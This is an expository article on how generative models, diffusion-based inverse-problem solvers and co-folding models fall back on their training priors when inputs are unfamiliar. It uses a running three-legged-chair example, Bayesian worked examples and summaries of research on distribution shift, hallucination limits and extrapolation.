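# How generative models fall back on their training data when inputs are unfamiliar

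## What it means to fall back on training data

A generative model is a neural network that produces new data, such as images, text, video or molecular structures, after training on a large collection of examples. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs resemble the examples, so nobody has to specify what a chair or a sentence looks like. The examples come from an unknown probability distribution, which makes some outputs common and others rare, and the network learns an approximation to it. Two recent textbooks, *Generative Models* by Lu (2026) and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* by Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), start from this aim.

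Most users want a particular output, so they supply an input, such as a caption, a blurred scan, or the first frames of a video. A conditional generative model learns the distribution of outputs x given an input c, written p(x | c). The part of the input that constrains the output is called the evidence, and it seldom determines the output completely. For example, a photograph of a chair's front doesn't show its back, so the model fills in the back from the training prior, which is the distribution of outputs it learned from its training data, before conditioning on the present input.

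A generative model works well when new inputs resemble its training data. When an input is unfamiliar, the output may shift away from what the input implies and toward what was usual in training, an error called fallback on the training prior.

In a hypothetical example, a furniture company trains a generator to take a photograph of a chair and draw the same chair from another angle. All ten thousand chairs in the training data have four legs. A customer then submits a photograph of a three-legged chair, with all three legs and the bare floor between them in plain view. The generator draws an attractive chair but gives it four legs, like every chair in its training data.

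A generator that located each leg in the photograph and worked out where it would appear from the new angle would have drawn three legs. Structural inference means working from the parts, relations or laws present in the input, by a method that still holds for unfamiliar cases. The training data cannot separate the two methods, because "draw the legs in the photograph" and "draw four legs" earn the same score on ten thousand four-legged chairs. Which method the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to learn when several fit the data.

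### How the models combine input and prior

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to an image over many small steps until only noise remains. The network receives a partly noised image x_t and the step number t, and predicts the noise ε in the image. Training minimises the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², as Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robotic Video World Models*, a survey of video generators for robotics. To produce a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, with coarse structure appearing before fine detail. The network can also take a photograph or caption as input, and a technique called guidance can strengthen that input's influence on each step.

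Image reconstruction shows the mixing of input and prior most plainly. An inverse problem asks for an unknown object, such as an image, from indirect, incomplete or noisy measurements of it. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, use Bayes' rule to split each step of a common family of diffusion solvers in two:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

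Here x is the image in progress, y is the measurement, and each term is a direction in which to change x. The first term on the right moves x toward images that were common in training. The second moves it toward data consistency, meaning agreement between the reconstruction and the measurements. Where the measurements constrain the image little, the first term determines the result. Many conditional generators don't separate these two influences, and training alone determines how strongly the input affects the output.

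The language models behind chatbots are mostly transformers that predict the next token, which is a short piece of text or, in some systems, a code for a patch of an image. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the earlier ones, and the program picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole sequence is therefore the product p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. At each step, a mechanism called attention weighs the earlier tokens, including the user's input. If "four legs" nearly always followed "a chair with" in training, the model gives "four" a high probability after those words unless a picture of a three-legged chair in the input outweighs the learned pattern.

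People adapt a trained model in two main ways. Fine-tuning continues training the model's weights on new data. Few-shot fine-tuning uses only a small number of examples, which can mean five in one study and hundreds in another. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts worked examples in the prompt, such as several photographs of stools with three and five legs, each beside a correct second view, and the model processes them together with the new photograph. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that adaptation restores. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on unfamiliar inputs and fine-tuning raises it to 70%, recovery is one half.

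### Distribution shift and its severity

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. Inputs from the first are in-distribution, and inputs from the second are out-of-distribution, or OOD. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) uses a precise version called covariate shift, in which the inputs come from a new distribution, P_OOD(x) ≠ P_train(x), but the rule that links input to correct output, P(y | x), stays the same. The chair is an example of covariate shift because the geometry that connects one view to another is the same for three legs as for four. The training examples therefore contained what a model would need to get the new one right.

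Shift severity is how much the inputs differ from the training data, and researchers measure it in at least three ways that need not agree. When a few numbers describe every case, the natural measure is how far those numbers fall outside the training range. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, train video generators on simulated balls and test them at sizes and speeds beyond those in training. When several parameters vary at once, the shape of the training range matters too. In one experiment on colliding balls, they left square patches of speed combinations out of training. Errors stayed small in patches surrounded by training points but became large outside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all those points. For chairs, this measure is easy to apply to leg length. It is harder to apply to leg count, because if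 every training chair has four legs, the range gives no way to judge whether three is near or far.

Another measure is similarity to the nearest training example. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) applies it to co-folding models, which predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. Its score multiplies the overlap between the two binding pockets by the overlap between the two molecules' positions and chemical features, so a case counts as familiar only if a training example has a similar molecule sitting in a similar way in a similar pocket. The result depends heavily on which features are compared. A common older rule treats proteins with less than 40% matching sequence as new, but Škrinjar and colleagues found that it missed many cases with the same fold, pocket and binding mode. Comparing volume alone would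 make the opposite mistake with the three-legged chair, which fills nearly the same space as some training chair but has a number of legs not found in any of the training chairs.

Another method is to train a classifier to tell new data from old. Kang, Setlur and colleagues train a deliberately simple classifier on both sets, then average the probability it gives that each new example belongs to the new set. The score is 0.5 when the sets are indistinguishable and 1 when they are perfectly separated. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar measure, the classifier's accuracy on data held back from its training. Both measures need a batch of new inputs, so neither works on a single odd chair. Both can also mislead. A hundred photographs of ordinary chairs with a watermark in the corner might score as close to 1 as a hundred photographs of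 three-legged chairs, even though the watermark may not harm the generator's performance.

Severity on any of these scales therefore describes the inputs, and whether the model fails on them is a separate question. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) points out that a test that detects a difference between two distributions does not establish how close they are, and a model may still do well when the detected difference is small. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) distinguishes out-of-distribution data from "out-of-task" data, on which a classifier performs badly. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, a study of one enzyme, reports that co-folding models can accurately reproduce the poses even of molecules unlike those in training.

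### Three forms of fallback

Suppose most of the chairs in the company's training data are brown with straight backs, and one is red with a round back and armrests. The customer's three-legged chair is also red with a round back, but it has no armrests. A model that falls back on its training data could now produce any of three different pictures, all showing a chair with four legs.

In the first picture the chair is brownish, straight-backed and a little blurred. The output has moved toward the average. Kang, Setlur and colleagues define the end point of this drift as the optimal constant solution, the one output that a network would give for every input if it had to ignore them all:

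f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i)

where the y_i are the N training outputs and L is the loss, the penalty for error that training minimises. With squared error, f* is the mean of the training outputs. With the usual loss for classification, it is the share of each label in the training set. Across eight datasets, they found that predictions moved closer to f* as their classifier score rose, with exceptions such as adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to cause errors. Their networks classify images and text or predict numbers, so the result carries over to generators only by analogy. A diffusion model has additional failures of its own, among them samples that fall between two familiar types.

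The second picture shows a red, round-backed chair with armrests. The generator has moved toward the nearest training example and picked up a feature unrelated to legs. Kang, Yue and colleagues report similar behaviour in video. They trained a model only on balls with speeds between 2.5 and 4.0, then gave it opening frames of slower balls. The speeds of the generated balls tended toward the faster speeds in the training data.

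The third picture keeps everything particular to the customer's chair (the red paint, the round back, the missing armrests) but adds a fourth leg. The output follows the familiar rule that chairs have four legs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often report two legs for a picture of a three-legged peacock. The rule can also be a law of nature. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) asked image generators for scenes in worlds where such laws differ. Every model scored lower on these prompts than on ordinary ones, though the best closed models, such as Nano Banana Pro, still did well.

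A model that falls back on the average of its training data, the nearest training case or a learned rule can make the same error each time, such as drawing the same wrong number of legs. To tell these forms apart, an experimenter has to vary features that each one would treat differently.

### Diagnosing fallback

A wrong answer on an unfamiliar input is weak evidence by itself. Three working criteria narrow the diagnosis.

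The first requirement for fallback is that the input determines a different answer from the one the training data suggests. If a cloth covers one corner of the customer's chair, the photograph fits three legs as well as four, so four is the sensible guess even if the chair turns out to have three. Jin and colleagues explain that inverse problems need such guesses because one set of measurements may be compatible with many images, and a prior has to select among them. This is a legitimate use of the training prior. To avoid confusing it with fallback, Wang and colleagues edit a single property of a picture, for example turning an octagonal stop sign into a diamond. They include the picture in the test only if two annotators who do not know the intended answer both arrive at it. Unedited pictures would not work because a model would give the same answer for a normal stop sign whether it looked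 at the picture or recalled what stop signs usually look like.

The error should also point toward the training data. If the generator drew two legs as often as four, or smeared the seat, that would be random error or plain poor quality. Hallucination is a wider term than fallback and covers any generated content that the evidence does not support, whether or not it looks realistic. A glass leg that matches nothing in the training set is a hallucination without being fallback. Verbatim memorization, the reproduction of a specific training example, overlaps with fallback only in part. The red chair with a fourth leg and no armrests copies no training picture, and a model can copy a training picture in response to a perfectly familiar input. (Whether a network builds a shape from the picture or recognises the object and retrieves a stored shape is a related question.)

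It is harder to show that a model's outputs move toward its training data than to show that its accuracy drops on unfamiliar inputs. Škrinjar and colleagues found that four co-folding models become less accurate as similarity to the training data falls, and concluded that the models largely memorize poses. The drop is consistent with memorization, but unfamiliar cases could simply be harder. Earlier studies reviewed in Hasyim's *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) provide stronger evidence, because they found that such models can keep a memorized pose even after mutations disrupt the pocket that held the molecule. Hasyim's own analysis of one model, Boltz-2, found physically reasonable changes of shape together with a bias toward states near the training data, so a model that shows signs of having learned physics may still fall back on its training data.

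The strongest test is to change the training data and see whether the error changes with it. If we retrain the chair generator on five-legged chairs and the customer's chair now comes out with five legs, the training set is the cause. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) ran this kind of experiment on brain scans in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They trained 33 models to convert one type of MRI image into another, using three training methods and eleven different shares of tumour images among the targets, from 0% to 100%. For CycleGAN, a method that learns from unpaired images, they kept the source scans half healthy and half tumorous. As tumours became more common among its target images, more of its converted test scans showed tumours, including scans of healthy brains. A classifier with 80% accuracy was used instead of a doctor to detect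 tumours, so its individual results are unreliable, but its errors alone would not produce a trend that follows the training mix. The method that only penalised pixel-by-pixel differences from the correct image was the least affected, though it too failed on tumours when its training set contained none.

Kang, Yue and colleagues added mirror-image videos, in which balls move the other way, to the training data. Some slow balls in the generated videos then reversed direction after the opening frames. This fits imitation of individual training cases better than drift toward the training average. With equal numbers of balls going left and right, the average velocity is zero, so drift toward the average would make the balls stall.

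The first two criteria may not rule out a rival explanation, that the model lacks the ability the task requires. A network that cannot count legs might well answer "four" because it has no better guess. Wang and colleagues distinguish a lack of ability from fallback on training data by putting examples in the prompt, reasoning that a few demonstrations can bring out an ability but are unlikely to create one. For the largest model they tested, sixteen examples raised accuracy by 27.2 percentage points on edited pictures and by 2.9 on unedited ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen by similar amounts on both.

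### Kinds of evidence

Few studies can apply all the criteria. Mathematical analysis can prove what happens when a learner combines evidence with the wrong prior, but not whether a trained network behaves like that learner. Experiments that train small models from scratch come closest to a full diagnosis, because the experimenter controls both the true answer and the training set. However, results from simulated worlds of balls, orbits and board games may not apply to models trained on much of the internet. Comparing outputs with a known training set can reveal the direction of errors in models that people use, but the evidence is usually correlational.

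Outsiders rarely know what data a large pretrained model was trained on. Tests with altered pictures or altered physics can show that a model gave the usual answer despite contrary evidence in the input, but we can only infer that it did so because that answer was frequent in the training data. Fine-tuning studies train the model on new data and measure how well it recovers. High recovery from a few examples shows that those examples were enough to repair the failure at that severity. It does not prove that the model has switched to structural inference. A generator fine-tuned on three-legged chairs may only have learned to draw three legs, and finding out would require testing it on chairs with five.

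## What probability theory predicts when the prior is wrong

Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to combine a prior with evidence. For an output x and evidence y,

p(x | y) = p(y | x) · p(x) / p(y)

The likelihood, p(y | x), is the probability of observing y if x is the truth. The prior, p(x), is the probability of x before any observation. For a trained generator, this is the training prior. The denominator p(y) is the same for every x, so the rule is often shortened to p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) p(x). The left side is the posterior, the distribution an ideal conditional generator would sample from.

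The rule includes no check that p(x) suits the input. A generator could therefore learn its training distribution perfectly, apply the rule without numerical error, and still go wrong on an input from a different distribution.

### Pull toward the training average

Suppose a model estimates the seat height of a chair from a noisy reading. The scale puts the average training chair at 0 and makes one unit equal to one standard deviation, so the prior is N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reading y equals the true height plus normal noise with variance s². The posterior is then normal too, with

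mean = y / (1 + s²) and variance = s² / (1 + s²)

A customer now submits a bar stool with a seat height of 5, and the reading is exactly right, y = 5. If the model reports the posterior mean, its estimate depends heavily on the noise distribution it assumes.

| Noise variance s² | Estimate | Posterior standard deviation | Distance from estimate to truth, in posterior standard deviations | Distance from the reading to 0, in standard deviations of training readings |
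|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.55 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.71 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 4.7 | 1.6 |

The noisier the instrument, the closer the estimate is to the training average. This is the right policy for ordinary chairs. When the noise variance is 9, a reading of 5 is nearly always a bad measurement of an ordinary chair, and an estimate of 0.5 minimizes the average squared error. But with the same policy, the estimate for the bar stool is 4.5 units too low.

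The variance formula doesn't contain y, so the posterior is exactly as narrow for a reading of 5 as for a reading of 0, and its standard deviation can't be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. The denominator p(y) can, because it measures how unusual the reading is under the training distribution. But the last column of the table shows that p(y) is a poor guide to the size of the error, which is small with the precise instrument, where the reading is extremely unusual, and large with the noisy one, where the reading looks unremarkable.

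More evidence reduces this kind of error. Averaging n independent readings divides the noise variance by n, so if a hundred readings from the worst instrument averaged 5, the estimate would rise from 0.5 to 4.59.

A few unusual training examples also help, and with them a more severe shift can produce a smaller error. Suppose 1% of the training chairs came from a much wider distribution, N(0, 100), while the rest still followed N(0, 1). With s² = 1, a reading of 5 would give an estimate of about 3.5 instead of 2.5, and a reading of 8 would give 7.9 instead of 4.0. The error is smaller at 8 because a reading that high is very unlikely under N(0, 1), so the posterior puts almost all its weight on the wide group.

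### A value that the input leaves out

The model also has to draw the chair's backrest, which the photograph doesn't show. In training, chairs with higher seats tended to have higher backs, and the correlation between the two heights (measured on the same kind of scale) was 0.9. Suppose the seat reading is 5, with no noise. The posterior for the backrest then has mean 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and standard deviation √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. But bar stools have high seats and very low backs, and this one's backrest height is −5. The posterior mean is off by 9.5 units, or almost 22 posterior standard deviations.

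Writing x₁ for the seat and x₂ for the backrest, Bayes' rule becomes

p(x₁, x₂ | y) ∝ p(y | x₁) · p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁)

The reading appears only in the first factor. A perfect reading fixes x₁ and so removes all influence of p(x₁), but p(x₂ | x₁) stays as the model learned it in training, so measuring the seat more accurately can't correct errors in the predicted backrest. Correcting them would take evidence that depends on the backrest itself, or fine-tuning on new examples to change the prior.

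The wrong backrest is not an example of fallback, because nothing in the input implied a value of −5. A method that gave the input more weight would do no better.

### Three types of inverse problem

Real measurements mix both situations. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer, 2026) sorts linear inverse problems by how much the measurement leaves undetermined. It writes the measurement as y = Ax + η, where the matrix A turns the true image x into measurements and η is noise. The nullspace of A contains every change v to the image that has no effect on the measurement, meaning Av = 0. In the chair example, A keeps the seat and discards the backrest, so the nullspace consists of all changes to the backrest alone.

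If v lies in the nullspace, x and x + v have the same likelihood, and dividing one posterior probability by the other cancels it:

p(x + v | y) / p(x | y) = p(x + v) / p(x)

The prior alone sets the odds between two such images, however precise the measurement is. This matters only if both images are plausible. Denker and colleagues therefore take the set of plausible images, keep those that agree with the measurements to within a chosen tolerance, and measure difficulty by the largest distance between any two that remain.

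In an ill-conditioned problem, the nullspace of A contains only zero, so measurements without noise would determine the image. But undoing A can amplify noise. Examples include removing a known blur and reconstructing an image from a low-dose CT scan taken from all angles. Less noise leaves fewer candidate images and weakens the prior's influence, as it did for the seat height.

An identifiable problem has a larger nullspace, but plausible images seldom differ only in ways that leave the measurements unchanged. If a program deletes 60% of the pixels in a photograph of a dog at random, countless images fit the remaining pixels, but nearly all of them look like static and only one looks like a dog. Prior knowledge is what singles out that image, and the result again depends less on the prior as the noise decreases.

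A non-identifiable problem has several plausible solutions that are far apart even when there is no noise. Examples include filling a missing block in a photograph, colouring a black-and-white picture, and reconstructing a 3D object from one view. The unseen backrest is of this type. Denker and colleagues place the types on a spectrum, and a change in equipment can move a problem along it. They class CT with 128 angles as ill-conditioned or identifiable, and CT with 8 angles as non-identifiable.

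Distribution shift can also change whether a problem is identifiable, because the model has to learn which images are plausible. Suppose the correlation between seat and backrest had been 0.999 in training. The seat would then have determined the backrest to within a standard deviation of 0.04, and the problem would have looked identifiable. The inference would still fail just as badly on the bar stool, even with the same camera.

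### When the evidence outweighs the prior

Statisticians have long known conditions under which enough data will correct a wrong prior. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a classical theorem on posterior consistency. The theorem states that the posterior concentrates on the truth as independent observations accumulate, provided that different truths produce different data and the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. If the prior rules out the truth, no amount of data will correct it. For unknowns with infinitely many dimensions, such as functions, *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) notes that there are both positive and negative results on consistency.

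An image problem usually supplies one corrupted picture with many pixels instead of many independent observations. For this case Jia and colleagues model the prior as a mixture of M normal distributions, each centred on one clean image, and represent different generators by different weights on the same M images. They assume that the ratio of any two weights lies between 1/C and C. They also assume that the best-fitting image beats the runner-up by a misfit of at least δ₀ per measurement. With m measurements, the probability that the posterior selects any other image is then at most

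C · M · exp(−δ₀ m)

The prior affects this bound only through the constant C, while the number of measurements is in the exponent. Deleting 70% of the pixels in a 256 × 256 colour image at random still leaves about 60,000 measurements, enough to outweigh a very lopsided set of prior weights. Enlarging a 16 × 16 colour image to that size provides only 768 measurements. A missing block causes a different problem, because images that agree outside the block can differ freely inside it, which shrinks δ₀ toward zero.

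The experiments follow this pattern. Jia and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on bedrooms to restore face photographs with randomly missing pixels. The results had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.76 decibels (a measure of pixel accuracy, where higher is better), compared with 33.78 when the same method used a model trained on faces. When they removed a large block from pictures of churches, a model trained on faces filled the hole with something that looked like part of a face.

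The bedroom model succeeded on faces partly because its prior was right about the pixel patterns that mattered for the task. Jia and colleagues measured how quickly pixels stop resembling each other with distance in generated images, and the curves for the bedroom and face models had a correlation of 0.9987. Both models had learned that nearby pixels tend to match, which is most of what a model needs to fill scattered gaps.

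The assumption about weights also excludes the hardest shifts, because every generator in the theorem gives some weight to the correct image. When Jia and colleagues checked the gap between the best and second-best fit on real photographs, they searched the dataset that contained the target. If the customer's three-legged chair is missing from the M images, exact inference in this model produces drift toward the nearest training example. The posterior settles on whichever chair fits best and adjusts it only in directions the measurement can register, so the parts in the nullspace come unchanged from that familiar chair.

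Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling*, allow a more general mismatch. True images come from a distribution R, the model has learned a different distribution P, and the method draws one reconstruction from P's posterior. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

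- The distance between P and R is no larger than the noise level σ.
- Each measurement combines all the pixels with random, normally distributed weights.
- The number of measurements is at least a constant times log N, where N is the number of balls of radius η that it takes to cover 99% of R, for some η ≥ σ.

The reconstruction then lies within a constant multiple of η of the true image with 97% probability. The paper also proves that no method can succeed with far fewer measurements, so in this setting a slightly wrong prior does almost no harm.

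Random weights make it very unlikely that two clearly different images produce similar measurements, whereas a camera that always misses the same corner gives no such protection. The limit on the mismatch is just as important. If every new object is a bar stool of height 5, the distance from N(0, 1) is about 5, so the theorem applies only when the noise level is at least 5, and it then permits errors of that size or more. In a version of the proof that limits the largest distance moved, ε, instead of the average, the mismatch can multiply the failure probability by as much as exp(2ε(ε + 2σ)m/σ²). This factor grows rapidly with the number of measurements, m, unless ε is small compared with σ.

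The guarantee also concerns typical images. If 1% of patients had scans 50σ from anything the model had learned, they would add only about 0.5σ to the Wasserstein-1 distance, so the theorem could still hold even if all of them received a wrong image.

Sprungk asks how far the posterior can move when the prior changes a little. For total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, he proves

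d(posterior, posterior′) ≤ (2/Z) · d(prior, prior′)

Here Z is the average likelihood under the prior, scaled so that a perfect fit counts as 1. For the seat height with s² = 1, Z is 0.71 when the reading is 0 and 0.0014 when it is 5. The constant 2/Z therefore rises from about 3 to almost 1,500, and at a reading of 5, changing the prior by a tenth of a percentage point is enough to make the bound uninformative. The posterior may move less than the bound allows, but the bound offers little assurance for inputs that are improbable under the prior.

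Z also falls as the instrument becomes more precise. This is compatible with the theorem that good data overwhelm the prior, because two very narrow posteriors can both lie near the truth yet barely overlap, in which case the total variation distance between them is large. According to the review *Operator learning meets inverse problems* (2025), stability bounds exist for the Wasserstein-1 distance but remain an open problem for the stronger Wasserstein-2 distance. A Wasserstein-2 bound would also limit how much the posterior's covariance, which describes its uncertainty, can change.

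### Limits on every reconstruction method

Some limits hold whether or not a method uses Bayes' rule. *The Troublesome Kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination and instability to the nullspace, or kernel, of the measurement A. If A cannot register a detail d, then an image x produces the same input with or without it, meaning A(x + d) = Ax. A method that correctly returns x + d when the detail is present must also return x + d when the true image is x, adding a detail that isn't there. If Ad is small but not zero, noise can hide the difference and nearly the same thing happens. *Deep Learning for MRI reconstruction*, DL4IA's tutorial on the paper, emphasises that the argument also applies to networks that do not overfit.

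The trade-off between accuracy and stability comes from the same observation. Suppose two images differ by 1 unit but their measurements differ by only 0.01. A method that reconstructs both correctly must turn an input change of 0.01 into an output change of 1, so it amplifies noise a hundredfold somewhere between the two measurements. A method that does not amplify noise this much must get at least one of the images wrong. Gottschling and colleagues prove that such failures, where they occur, are not rare, and that standard training may encourage them.

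These theorems do not identify which of the two images a method will get wrong, but the training data can determine which. A network trained mostly on scans that contain the detail is likely to be accurate on x + d, and will then add the detail to healthy scans. If most of its training scans lacked the detail, it would instead tend to erase real ones. Cohen, Luck and Honari saw a similar trend when they varied the share of tumour images.

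*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) quantifies unavoidable hallucination. Given a bounded set of realistic images and a maximum noise level, the feasible set for a measurement contains every realistic image that could have produced it. A method is consistent if its outputs match the measurements to within the noise level. A consistent method can hallucinate only details that change the noise-free measurements by at most twice the noise level. If its outputs are also realistic, its error cannot exceed the largest distance between two images in the feasible set.

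Iagaru and colleagues also prove a lower limit. Let η be any size below half that diameter. Suppose that a method always returns realistic images, and that either it is consistent and its outputs for the measurement lie within η of one another, or noise moves its outputs by no more than η. Then, for some image in the feasible set and some noise, the method's outputs will lie within η of an image with a false detail and at least η from the true image. The limit depends only on the measurement process, the noise and the set of realistic images, so no choice of network removes it.

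The chair example shows why. If backrests of 4.5 and −5 are both realistic for a seat height of 5, any single answer misses at least one of them by 4.75 or more. Without better measurements, a method can return either several very different chairs or a compromise near −0.25 that resembles no real chair. In an image, that compromise would usually appear as blur, which has the advantage of looking like a failure. *The Double-Edged Sword* gives a related result for image restoration, proving that higher perceptual quality comes with greater uncertainty in the error.

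The lower limit has a practical weakness under distribution shift. Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter of a feasible set from sample images, and the estimate approaches the true value from below as the sample grows. But if the samples came only from the training distribution, even a very large sample would contain no bar stools, so the estimated diameter would be far too small for the bar stool.

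### Where real networks depart from exact inference

Trained generators only approximate the posterior, which adds further errors. Jalal and colleagues prove their theorem for exact samples but run their experiments with Langevin dynamics, which moves an image step by step toward higher posterior probability while adding random noise. This method reaches the correct distribution only in the limit of infinitely many, ever smaller steps. Some diffusion solvers handle the measurements worse than Langevin dynamics does, and Denker and colleagues found that one popular solver gets no closer to the truth as the measurement noise goes to zero.

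Even when the prior is correct, the method for choosing an output can produce a default answer. Jalal and colleagues describe a distribution that yields an all-black image 1% of the time and otherwise draws from a continuous range of pictures. Each picture in that range has zero probability, so a method that returns the most probable image always returns the black one and is wrong 99% of the time. Sampling from the posterior avoids this problem.

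A more basic problem is that a network may not learn exact inference where it has little or no data. With a noise variance of 1, the best estimate of seat height is always half the reading. But only about one training reading in 5,000 exceeds 5, so training hardly penalises a network that halves readings up to 3 and gives 1.5 for anything higher. Such a network would put the bar stool at 1.5, well below the 2.5 that exact inference gives.

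Departures from exact inference can also help. A training set of ten thousand four-legged chairs does not determine how probable a three-legged chair should be. A model that learned chairs as whole shapes might give a three-legged chair so little probability that almost no amount of evidence would lead it to infer one, whereas a model that learned legs as separate parts, each with its own position, could give it enough probability for a clear photograph to outweigh the prior. The network's inductive bias determines which kind of model results.

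## Why trained networks drift toward default outputs

Bayes' rule moves an estimate toward the training average when the evidence is noisy. A trained network can drift toward the same average even when the evidence is clear, because an unfamiliar input may produce only a weak signal inside the network. Kang, Setlur and colleagues offer this mechanism to explain their broader hypothesis that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions approach the optimal constant solution f*, the single output with the lowest average loss over the training set.

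The experiments used squared error, the usual classification loss and a loss that trains a network to predict a mean and a standard deviation. For the third loss, f* is the mean and standard deviation of all the labels. On unfamiliar inputs, a network that estimated seat heights this way would revert to the average height with a wide margin of error.

The eight datasets included product reviews and photographs of objects, skin lesions and faces. The shifted test sets contained blurred or noisy pictures, sketches, data from patients in other countries and reviews by new users. Predictions were generally closer to f* on test sets with higher classifier scores.

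Shrinking outputs could produce part of this pattern. As a classifier's raw outputs all approach zero, its probabilities become equal, which is the optimal constant prediction if every class is equally common. But the networks that predicted a standard deviation gave larger values on unfamiliar inputs, which the hypothesis predicts and shrinkage alone does not.

The evidence is thinner for transformers than for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a picture. All the image networks were convolutional, and the only transformer was a text model tested on Amazon reviews. Of the shifted reviews, the experimenters kept only those the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice alone could have moved the predictions closer to f*.

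### How the signal fades

Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers φ that describes the input so far. It multiplies φ by a weight matrix W, adds fixed numbers b, called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ:

φ_next = σ(Wφ + b)

Only the term Wφ depends on the input. Training tends to make W respond strongly to the few directions in which φ varies on the training data, and weakly to the rest.

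Suppose W keeps the first coordinate of φ and discards the second. A training input with φ = (1, 0) produces a signal of 1. An unfamiliar input with φ = (0.6, 0.8) has the same length but produces a signal of only 0.6. If every layer weakened the signal by the same factor, about 8% would remain after five layers. The biases would keep their full size, so they would largely determine the output.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues looked for each part of this process in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, a smaller share of φ lay in the main directions of W, and Wφ shrank in the later layers. They also calculated each network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, leaving only the biases, and found that it was close to f*. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection,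 showed the same trends when tested on sketches and artistic renditions.

The theory covers the simpler case of deep networks that separate two classes. In very deep and wide networks, gradient descent (the usual training method) favours weight matrices that respond almost entirely to one direction, so inputs outside that direction shrink easily. If the last layer has a bias, its value depends on the labels of the training points that the network separates least clearly. The bias approximates f* only if those points have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

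The exceptions also fit the mechanism. Adversarial digits produced stronger signals than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from f*. Impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, had the same effect on a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. The network's estimates rose, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurred faces produced weaker signals and predictions closer to f*.

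A separate classifier can therefore classify an input as unfamiliar even when that input activates the network strongly. This may be true of the three-legged chair, since its seat, back and individual legs all resemble those of training chairs. A generator could then process the photograph with little loss of signal and still add a fourth leg, because it had learned that chairs have four legs and no training example contradicted this. Loss of signal explains drift toward the average better than it explains this kind of error.

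Drift toward a default can be useful. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible response to a picture: +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is −3.5, so the optimal constant solution favours abstaining. The network abstained more often as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training.

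### Networks that diverge or extrapolate correctly

Small networks often behave differently. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. If the training points are evenly spread, the optimal constant output is 3. One network used ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The graph of such a network is made of straight pieces, and the last piece extends indefinitely. Above x = 3, its prediction is roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the correct answer is 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, so neither network returned to 3.

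A ReLU network can also extrapolate correctly. The function |x| consists of two straight pieces, and a network trained on an interval around the corner extends both with almost no error. Rocha and colleagues say this requires that the network can represent the true rule exactly and that the training data is sufficient to identify that rule. Training data that covers only three teeth of a sawtooth fails the second condition because it does not determine the shape of the next forty-seven.

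They expect divergence in networks that predict unbounded numbers from a few inputs and lack normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal signal. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) supports part of this account. It proves that in infinitely wide networks without normalization, some training sets lead to extremely large predictions far from the data, and that a single normalization layer prevents this. But Kang, Setlur and colleagues found similar fading in image networks with and without normalization, so normalization cannot be its only cause.

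Thus, only some networks tend to revert to f*, and only on some inputs. *Into the danger zone* (2026), a theoretical paper on regression, points to growing evidence from scientific applications that trained networks often generalize much further than pessimistic guarantees imply.

### What a generator's default would be

Generators may also revert to f*, but this is an inference from how these networks behave. If a generator is trained to give its training outputs high probability, its best prediction without any input is the distribution of those outputs. Samples from that distribution would be varied, ordinary chairs rather than a blurred average.

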